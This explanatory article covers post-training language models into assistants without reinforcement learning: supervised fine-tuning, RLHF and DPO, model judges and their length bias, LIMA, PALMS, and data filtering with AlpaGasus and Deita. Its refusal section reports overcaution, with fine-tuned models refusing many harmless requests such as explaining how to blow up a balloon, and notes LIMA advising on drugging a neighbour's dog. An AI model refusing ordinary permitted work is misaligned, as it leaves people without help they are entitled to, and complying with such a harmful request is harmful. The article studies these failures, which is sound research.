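# Building a helpful assistant from small curated datasets and self-training, without reinforcement learning

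## From a base model to an assistant: the training methods involved

Developers first train a large language model on web pages, textbooks, academic papers and computer code to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Developers make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by giving a base model further training, called post-training, which makes it answer questions and carry out instructions.

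The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This takes a lot of labelling, computing power and engineering. From 2023 on, several research groups looked for less demanding methods. Some fine-tuned a base model on a small set of well-chosen examples. Others trained a model repeatedly on the best of its own answers, or on a selected part of a preference dataset. Most of the original experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models.

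### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because more questions are a plausible continuation of the first. Lambert also shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly began with George W. Bush, but went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

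Smaller and newer base models behave the same way. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, describe a prompt that calls for a creative solution to the problem of Clara, an overworked student. Llama-3.1-8B Base added another question about what Clara should do. Gemma-3-12B Base wrote a marking scheme, with partial credit for good ideas. Programming prompts that ended with the symbol closing a block of code often produced no output, probably because that symbol tends to come at the end of a document. A base model that does answer may keep writing afterwards. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used two old base models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, whose answers had to be cut off where the model started writing the next question.

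A base model may give a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to give the right one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that pretraining optimises for plausible continuations, and that correct answers are a by-product. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer on purpose and then explains the mistake. A base model that answers an exam question wrongly may be continuing such a page, so its error is weak evidence about what it could do after fine-tuning.

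*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that the pretraining data of recent base models may include the output of other language models. If so, these models have already been trained on a lot of assistant-style writing, and researchers may credit a small fine-tuning set with an effect of pretraining.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. They first put each example into a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers where the user's and the assistant's messages start. These markers are unlikely to occur in the pretraining text. In the fine-tuning data, a successful answer always follows the assistant's marker, so, according to Chan and colleagues, the marker comes to signal that a successful answer should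 come next.

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These tokens add about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, so the least likely token has the most effect on the training step. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the tokens of the prompt usually do not count.

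*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the objectives of SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT raises the probability of fixed answers from a dataset. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model, scores them and raises the expected score. An SFT dataset has no information about how good an answer is or which answers to avoid.

For a sense of what counts as a small dataset, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

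### The three steps of RLHF

The standard method for turning a base model into an assistant comes from InstructGPT, a family of assistants that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers to prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), making 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's answers, so held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop training.

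**A reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI then took a fine-tuned model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trained it with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *r* is the score, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The resulting reward model picked the answer that people preferred in about 72% of cases, and in about 70% when the people were contractors whose rankings had not gone into its training. The contractors themselves agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

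**Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model generated answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise the quantity

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model gives its own answers more probability than the SFT model did, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

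The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, they preferred InstructGPT in 71%, so a good prompt closes part of the gap without any training. SFT alone ranked between prompted GPT-3 and the full InstructGPT method.

### Direct preference optimization

The third step is the awkward one, because it means running several large models at once and generating text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. They started from the objective above and wrote down its exact solution, in which the best possible model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this equation around expresses the reward in terms of the model's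 own probabilities, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra quantity cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs, each one a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

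The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, kept unchanged. The term $h(y_w)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and $h(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. Training lowers the loss by increasing $h(y_w)$ relative to $h(y_l)$. The factor $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference, as in RLHF. The logistic function and the logarithm turn the difference between the two terms into a penalty that is large for pairs in the wrong order and small for pairs the model already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

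At the start of training both terms are zero, so there is no gap and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Wider use came slowly, and Lambert dates the first influential DPO models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, to late 2023. He attributes their success to a lower learning rate.

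### Scoring an assistant

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so most of the evidence about these methods comes from comparing models' answers. The most direct way is to have people read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which people pick its answer, and it means little unless the other model is named. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes from visitors, who learn which models they compared only after voting.

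Human votes are slow and expensive, and researchers often use a model judge instead, that is, a language model that scores or compares the answers. Two benchmarks of this kind come up again and again:

- MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 grades each answer on a scale of ten.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model.

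*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for using models as judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

Judges' scores can miss gains in knowledge from additional training data. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its score on MT-Bench, where judges rate the answers, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Fine-tuning on the whole collection, about 77 times as much text, gave nearly the same score, 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the small set raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the whole collection raised it to 47.1.

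Judges also have biases unrelated to quality. Zheng and colleagues showed three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict holds. Judges may also favour their own writing, but the study had too little evidence to settle this. Wrong answers can also mislead them. GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions to simple mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

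The bias towards long answers is the most harmful here because fine-tuning so easily changes how much a model writes. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Using a strong judge does not solve the problem, however. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied only the length instruction given to one version of GPT-4. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

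Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two instructions produced win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation between the ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction adjusts only for length, not for lists, headings or a confident tone. Win rates from before 2024 generally don't include it.

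Later judges are better in some respects, but the improvement is uneven. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested still favoured longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The review of earlier work in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that fake references and rich formatting sway both model judges and people, and that reward models also favour long answers. If a reward model selects long answers for training and a judge with the same bias scores the resulting assistant, the score can rise even if the assistant has not improved.

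### Three meanings of "without reinforcement learning"

Researchers use the phrase for procedures that differ a good deal in what they need.

In the strictest sense, there is **no preference signal**. Nobody ranks or scores competing answers, and the model only imitates examples. This category includes fine-tuning on examples that people wrote or picked by hand, such as the 1,000 used in the 2023 LIMA experiment, and fine-tuning on a random sample or the longest answers from a pool. Human preferences still enter indirectly if an assistant trained with RLHF wrote the answers. They can also enter through model selection. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model's scores to choose the final version of their SFT model, so human preferences influenced even that baseline.

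In a looser sense, **a preference signal is used only to select the training examples**. A person, a reward model or a model judge decides which answers to keep, and the model is then trained on them with ordinary SFT. This covers filtering a large pool of instructions by a model's quality ratings, and rejection sampling, where the model generates several answers to each prompt and trains on the best. The procedure is the same if the answers are selected by a test, such as running a program or checking the result of a sum, but the signal is then correctness instead of preference. It is debatable whether this procedure is free of reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats such filtering as SFT weighted by reward, and Lambert lists rejection sampling as the most basic RLHF technique.

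The third sense applies when **a preference signal enters a supervised loss**, as in DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues call "RL-free". This includes training on a chosen subset of a preference dataset, and self-training in which a model ranks its own answers and learns from the resulting pairs. The rejected answers shape the model directly, whereas rejection sampling discards them. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or text generation during training, but it still needs comparisons made by people or an automated method.

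## Writing a thousand examples by hand

In 2021, before OpenAI published InstructGPT, two of its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers to improve what it wrote about sensitive subjects. Two years later, researchers from Meta and three universities used 1,000 examples to turn a base model into a general assistant, which they called LIMA. They wrote only about a fifth of the examples themselves and took the rest from websites and an existing dataset.

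### OpenAI's 80 questions and answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories of sensitive subject, including abuse, health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down how the model should treat each one. On health, for example, it should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and the other ten covered categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, using outlines for the ten sensitive ones. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explained that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. The whole dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model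 behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's training data.

The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 for two passes through the data and tested them on 40 new questions, five per category. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. The largest model's average rating rose in all eight categories, from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics and behaviour, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Only six of the 40 questions resembled one in the training set, so the improvement extended to questions the model had not been trained on. Larger models improved more. On most capability tests, the largest model stayed within 1% of its earlier score.

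The fine-tuned model's answers were better on average, but some were still bad. When a question described a teacher sexually abusing a pupil, the model recognised the abuse and advised telling someone, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

Solaiman and Dennison also checked whether any well-written text would have the same effect by fine-tuning control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. An automatic classifier rated the control models' output as less toxic than the base models' output, but more toxic than that of the models trained on the 80 answers. The control passages were ordinary prose without questions, so part of the difference may come from the question-and-answer format rather than the positions in the answers.

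The researchers' first attempt had failed because of the writing. One of them, who was not a professional writer, wrote the examples herself, and the model's answers were no better than hers. They also ran small trials to find out how many examples they needed. The largest model mostly stopped improving at punctuation, suitable length and answering the question at around 60 examples. These are fairly basic skills, and harder ones may need more examples.

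### The sources of LIMA's examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, wanted prompts that varied widely and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They expected a small dataset to be enough because of what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches a style of answering. Their examples came from five sources:

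| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 400 | 527 | Automatic filters on the top answers |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 | Random sample across 19 categories |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | 274 | Hand selection from popular posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | One example from each of 50 tasks |
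| The researchers | 200 | 334 | Their own prompts and answers |

By these averages, about half of the answer text came from wikiHow, and the researchers wrote about a tenth themselves. LIMA's dataset is therefore closer to a carefully filtered collection than to a hand-written one.

The Stack Exchange examples took the most filtering. Zhou and colleagues split the site's communities into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, then took 200 examples from each group, sampling so that the largest communities didn't dominate. Within each community, they chose the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and blocks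 of code.

For wikiHow, the researchers used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer, and changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". Reddit's most popular replies are often jokes, so the researchers selected examples from it by hand. They used only stories and poems from Reddit for training.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the examples themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. Many of the answers acknowledge the question before answering it. For instance, the answer to a request for an interesting fact about geography opens with a line introducing some facts, then lists them. Early trials suggested that this consistent pattern improved the model. The researchers suspected that the opening line helps the model reason step by step, but they report no figures for this.

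### Training and choosing when to stop

Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA with ordinary SFT. Training made 15 passes through the data in batches of 32 examples, or about 470 updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. They put a special marker at the end of every turn so that the model would learn where to stop. They also used dropout, which makes memorising harder by setting some of the values inside the network to zero at random during training. The dropout rate rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top one.

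Deciding when to stop training was harder. The researchers tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples kept out of the training set. Perplexity rose during training, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data. But the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers rose too. OpenAI had seen the same pattern with InstructGPT.

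Zhou and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and picked one from between the fifth and tenth passes, judging by its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside. This choice brings in some human preference, as it did with InstructGPT's SFT model. Anyone who follows the recipe needs time to read answers as well as write them.

### LIMA against five other assistants

The test set had 300 prompts, 230 from a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was significantly better. Four of the other models were commercial assistants. The fifth, Alpaca 65B, was LIMA's base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

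| Other model | LIMA's answer better | Neither significantly better | Other model's answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |

LIMA's answers were rated equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF, in 65%. These headline figures count ties in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a worker who sees no significant difference between two answers has not called them equal. Excluding ties, LIMA won 24% of comparisons with GPT-4, 44% with Bard and 56% with DaVinci003.

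The win over Alpaca is the most informative result, because both models started from the same base model. Training on a thousand examples worked better than training on 52,000. The reason is less clear, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and in how long the answers are, and longer answers tend to win such comparisons.

The win over DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF, because DaVinci003 had a different base model. The wins over DaVinci003 and Alpaca are also not independent, because DaVinci003 generated the examples used to train Alpaca, according to *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, a newsletter that reviewed the datasets of 2023.

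The crowd workers' verdicts were fairly consistent. On 50 shared comparisons, two workers agreed 82% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them chose a tie. GPT-4, also used as a judge, agreed with the workers 78% of the time and preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. The other models' answers all date from April 2023, so the percentages don't indicate how a model like LIMA would compare with a current assistant.

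The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups so that different people would write the training and test prompts, but they admit in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that the data reflects their shared assumptions. They checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, 43 of which were to prompts with a training example in a related format. Overall, they rated 50% of the answers excellent and another 38% acceptable. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 45% of the answers were excellent and 35% acceptable. That is only slightly worse, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out a larger drop.

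Another complaint in the forum critique is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. One reader replied that human comparisons are generally more informative than benchmarks, many of which have faulty questions or may have leaked into the training data. Both kinds of test are useful here, because human comparisons alone could miss a knowledge gap like the one Zheng and colleagues found between models trained on small and large datasets.

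### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples each time, because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT then graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

Filtering the Stack Exchange data raised the score from 3.33 to 3.83. Data from wikiHow, which has good answers but only how-to prompts, scored lower than the filtered data, at 3.49. The researchers took this as evidence that varied prompts help, though they concede that the two sources may differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000 did not improve the score.

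The grading scale weakens these results. ChatGPT's instructions reserved the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and they rewarded detail throughout. The filters removed short answers and kept lists, so they may have raised the grade through format alone. In the test of quantity, all the extra examples came from the same network of sites, so the flat result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding new kinds of prompt.

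Later work on newer base models supports LIMA's small dataset size more than its careful selection of examples. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...*, fine-tuned ten base models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. LIMA's examples brought no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. With three of the models, they also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000, and the larger sets had no consistent advantage. The best predictor of improvement was how well the base model could already predict the training text.

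Ten of their twelve benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where the style of an answer matters little, so their result is weak evidence about the open-ended requests LIMA was mainly meant to handle. And if newer base models have already seen assistant-style text in pretraining, almost any thousand reasonable examples might be enough.

### Thirty conversations and six formats

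LIMA's training set contained only single questions with single answers. The model could still hold a conversation and refer back to earlier turns, but in six out of ten test chats it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 conversations, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model from the base model on all 1,030 examples.

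The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. The new model did better overall in seven of the ten chats and tied in the other three. This is a large effect for 30 examples, but ten chats are a small sample, and the researchers did the grading themselves, knowing what result they hoped for.

An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt prescribed the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with certain sections. Zhou and colleagues added six examples with requirements of this kind, including a product page with three named sections. Afterwards the model could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, even though the training set had no marketing plans. The researchers tried only a few such prompts and show two of them, so the evidence is anecdotal.

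Not all newer base models need examples of conversation. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four of them on about 450,000 single questions and answers. OLMo-2 13B scored 7.50 on the first questions of MT-Bench and 5.39 on the follow-ups. It scored 6.50 on the follow-ups when trained on Magpie, a dataset that includes conversations. But the other three models did better on follow-ups with the single questions than with Magpie. It makes sense to test a model in conversation first and write dialogues only if it struggles.

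### Thirteen refusals

Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious in some way. The researchers wrote answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts from the test set. It responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20.

LIMA did worst when malicious intent was implicit. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked for something untraceable to slip into its food. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. As the forum critique points out, Zhou and colleagues didn't try these prompts on the other assistants, so it is hard to tell how difficult they were. In any case, four failures in ten would be too many for a public product.

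Refusals make up a larger share of later small datasets. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000, or 10%, compared with 1.3% in LIMA. But adding more refusals can also make the model turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The wording of the refusals affects how often this happens. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, combined 1,024 general examples with 256 refusals and trained several base models on different versions of the refusals. When the refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, as is usual, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% and 41% of the harmless requests in two test sets. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the refusals gave the reason without the apology, it answered 71% and 60%.

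The model became slightly less safe. It still complied with 2% of harmful requests on one test set, but its compliance rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the specific danger worked better than general ones. For example, a refusal to help forge money should mention counterfeiting, not just "this kind of behavior". With specific reasons, the model answered 80% and 72% of the harmless requests and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful ones.

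### What to write first

Labour is the main obstacle to this approach. Zhou and colleagues describe the mental effort of writing such examples as significant and hard to scale up, and the survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) adds that depending on people makes it hard to extend a hand-written dataset to new subjects. A company can assign more people to the work, as the software firm Databricks did in 2023 when it had its employees write 15,000 examples. A small team has to choose its examples more carefully, and the order in which it writes them matters.

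The test prompts should be collected first, from people who will not write training examples and have not discussed the task with those who will. LIMA ran into trouble on this point. Choosing between saved copies of the model requires another 50 or so prompts.

The next step is to write a page of rules for the answers, covering tone, length, structure and how to handle requests the assistant should refuse. OpenAI told its writers to avoid the first person, personal anecdotes and contractions, and to open with a sentence that gave a simplified answer. Other rules may suit another assistant better, but it is important that every writer follows the same ones and that a good writer edits the results, given how OpenAI's first attempt turned out.

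People's time is probably better spent writing prompts than writing answers. Ma and colleagues took people's requests to chatbots and had a strong assistant, Llama 3.1 405B, write new answers. They compared the result with a version of Magpie in which the same assistant had written both the prompts and the answers. With 49,052 examples from each, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 on MT-Bench after training on the human prompts and 5.61 after training on the machine-written ones. The comparison isolates the effect of the prompts well, though it used far more than a thousand examples and a model judged the responses.

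A team can therefore collect real requests, have a strong assistant draft the answers, and edit the drafts to fit the team's rules. The drafts will contain some of that assistant's errors and habits. Checking the licence first is also worthwhile, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

A first batch of 60 to 100 examples, covering as many kinds of task as possible, is enough for a trial run. The team can then read the model's answers to prompts set aside for testing and write more examples where the answers fail. It may need half a dozen for a format the model gets wrong, a few dozen conversations if the model loses track of what was said earlier, and refusals that give a specific reason. After adding refusals, the team needs to check that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. If more examples of one kind stop improving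 the answers, it is better to look for a new kind of prompt than to write another thousand similar ones.

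## Filtering a large pool down to a few thousand examples

A team without the time to write a thousand good examples can download a much larger collection and discard most of it. By mid-2023 several such collections were public. Language models had written many of the answers, and a fair number were wrong or empty. To filter them, the team chooses a scoring rule instead of writing examples, and any bias in that rule ends up in the training data.

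Researchers still compare new filtering methods with AlpaGasus and Deita, both from 2023. AlpaGasus scores each example separately and keeps those above a threshold. Deita learns its scores from rankings and also removes near-duplicates.

### AlpaGasus: one score per example

The Alpaca dataset has 52,002 examples. Each consists of an instruction, sometimes a text to apply it to, and an answer from DaVinci003. Some answers are useless. When the instruction was to design a company logo, the answer was a placeholder for "no output". Another answer classified a banana as "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

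Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to find such examples. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Send ChatGPT the instruction and the answer, and ask it to score the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5 and explain the score.
2. Look at how the scores are distributed and choose a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, or 18% of the dataset.
3. Fine-tune LLaMA on these examples with the same settings as the original Alpaca model.

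The logo and the banana both scored 2.0. Higher up the scale, the score depends less on accuracy. ChatGPT described a comparison of commercial and investment banks as mostly accurate but gave it only 4.0, partly because it lacked detail and specific examples. A threshold of 4.5 therefore removes many answers that are correct but lack detail. The choice of threshold also matters a great deal, since a model trained on all of the roughly 39,000 examples that scored 4.0 or more was only about as good as one trained on the full dataset.

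GPT-4 compared the filtered and full-data models on 730 prompts from four test sets, judging each pair of answers in both orders. It preferred the filtered model, AlpaGasus, on all four sets, with both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Three people then compared the two larger models on 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. The human study was small, but the result is clear, with AlpaGasus winning 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

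To check that the gain didn't come simply from using fewer examples, Chen and colleagues also trained on 9,229 examples picked at random. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the filtered set. The benchmark scores of the 7-billion-parameter models were much closer:

| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
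| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the model trained on filtered data solved one more than the model trained on randomly selected data. The largest difference from full-data training is on MMLU, where filtering lowered the smaller model's score from 40.86 to 38.78. The larger model's score also fell, from 47.89 to 46.12. Random selection led to lower MMLU scores than filtering at both sizes.

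Chen and colleagues compared models trained on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 filtered examples with one trained on their full set of 9,229. The full set gave the best model on all four test sets, though about 6,000 examples were enough to match Alpaca. LIMA, by contrast, reported no gain from increasing its filtered data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples. One possible reason for the difference is the length of training. Every AlpaGasus model of this size made three passes through its data, so the number of updates rose from about 70 with 3,000 examples to 216 with 9,229.

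The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Of 718 examples that mentioned one of four programming languages, 85 passed, whereas about 127 would have passed at the average rate. AlpaGasus had no advantage over Alpaca on seven of 29 skills in one test set, including code generation. A team that cares about a particular skill can avoid this shift in the mix by setting a quota for each category and filtering within it.

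Chen and colleagues also tried the method on other data. Filtering by ChatGPT's scores reduced the 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees to 2,996, and GPT-4 again rated the model trained on the smaller set higher. Filtering helped less when GPT-4 had written Alpaca's answers, probably because there were fewer bad ones to remove. The model trained on the best quarter of those examples did better on two of the four test sets than the model trained on all of them, and about the same overall.

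Training the smaller model took 14 minutes instead of 80 and cost about $5 instead of $27, but these figures exclude the cost of scoring the examples. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of scoring 52,000 examples this way with a newer OpenAI model at $178. At that price, a team would have to train the smaller model about eight times before the savings covered the scoring.

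### Deita: learning scores from rankings

A filter that keeps a fixed number of examples has to rank them, and scoring each example separately works poorly for this because many get the same score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, asked ChatGPT to rate the complexity of a request for a restaurant review and three increasingly demanding versions of it. Scored one at a time, the original got 4 and the other three all got 8. A simple request for a birthday wish also got 8, as did a version with several extra requirements.

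Liu and colleagues instead had ChatGPT score all the versions of a request together. The restaurant requests got 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the birthday requests 1, 2, 4 and 6. When ChatGPT scores a request alone, it has nothing to compare it with and tends to give the same few scores. Scoring the versions together keeps the topic constant and makes differences in complexity easier to see.

They used this to build two scorers:

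1. They took 2,000 random examples from Alpaca.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times, making it more complex each time by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones or requiring more steps of reasoning.
3. ChatGPT ranked and scored the six versions in a single prompt.
4. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict these scores from the instruction alone. This became the complexity scorer.
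5. They repeated the process with answers, which ChatGPT rewrote to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. This produced a quality scorer, which reads both the instruction and the answer.

After that, scoring a new example doesn't require ChatGPT, so the scorers can process a pool of hundreds of thousands of examples. A conversation's score is the sum of its turns' scores, which favours long conversations.

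Another weakness is that some of the rewritten instructions in the rankings are wordier without being much harder. One birthday request that used "canines, felines, avians" instead of "animals" and asked for "felicitations" scored 4, while a plainer version asking for nearly the same thing scored 2. The rewritten answers also tend to be longer than the originals. The scorers may therefore have learned to reward ornate wording and length as well as complexity and quality.

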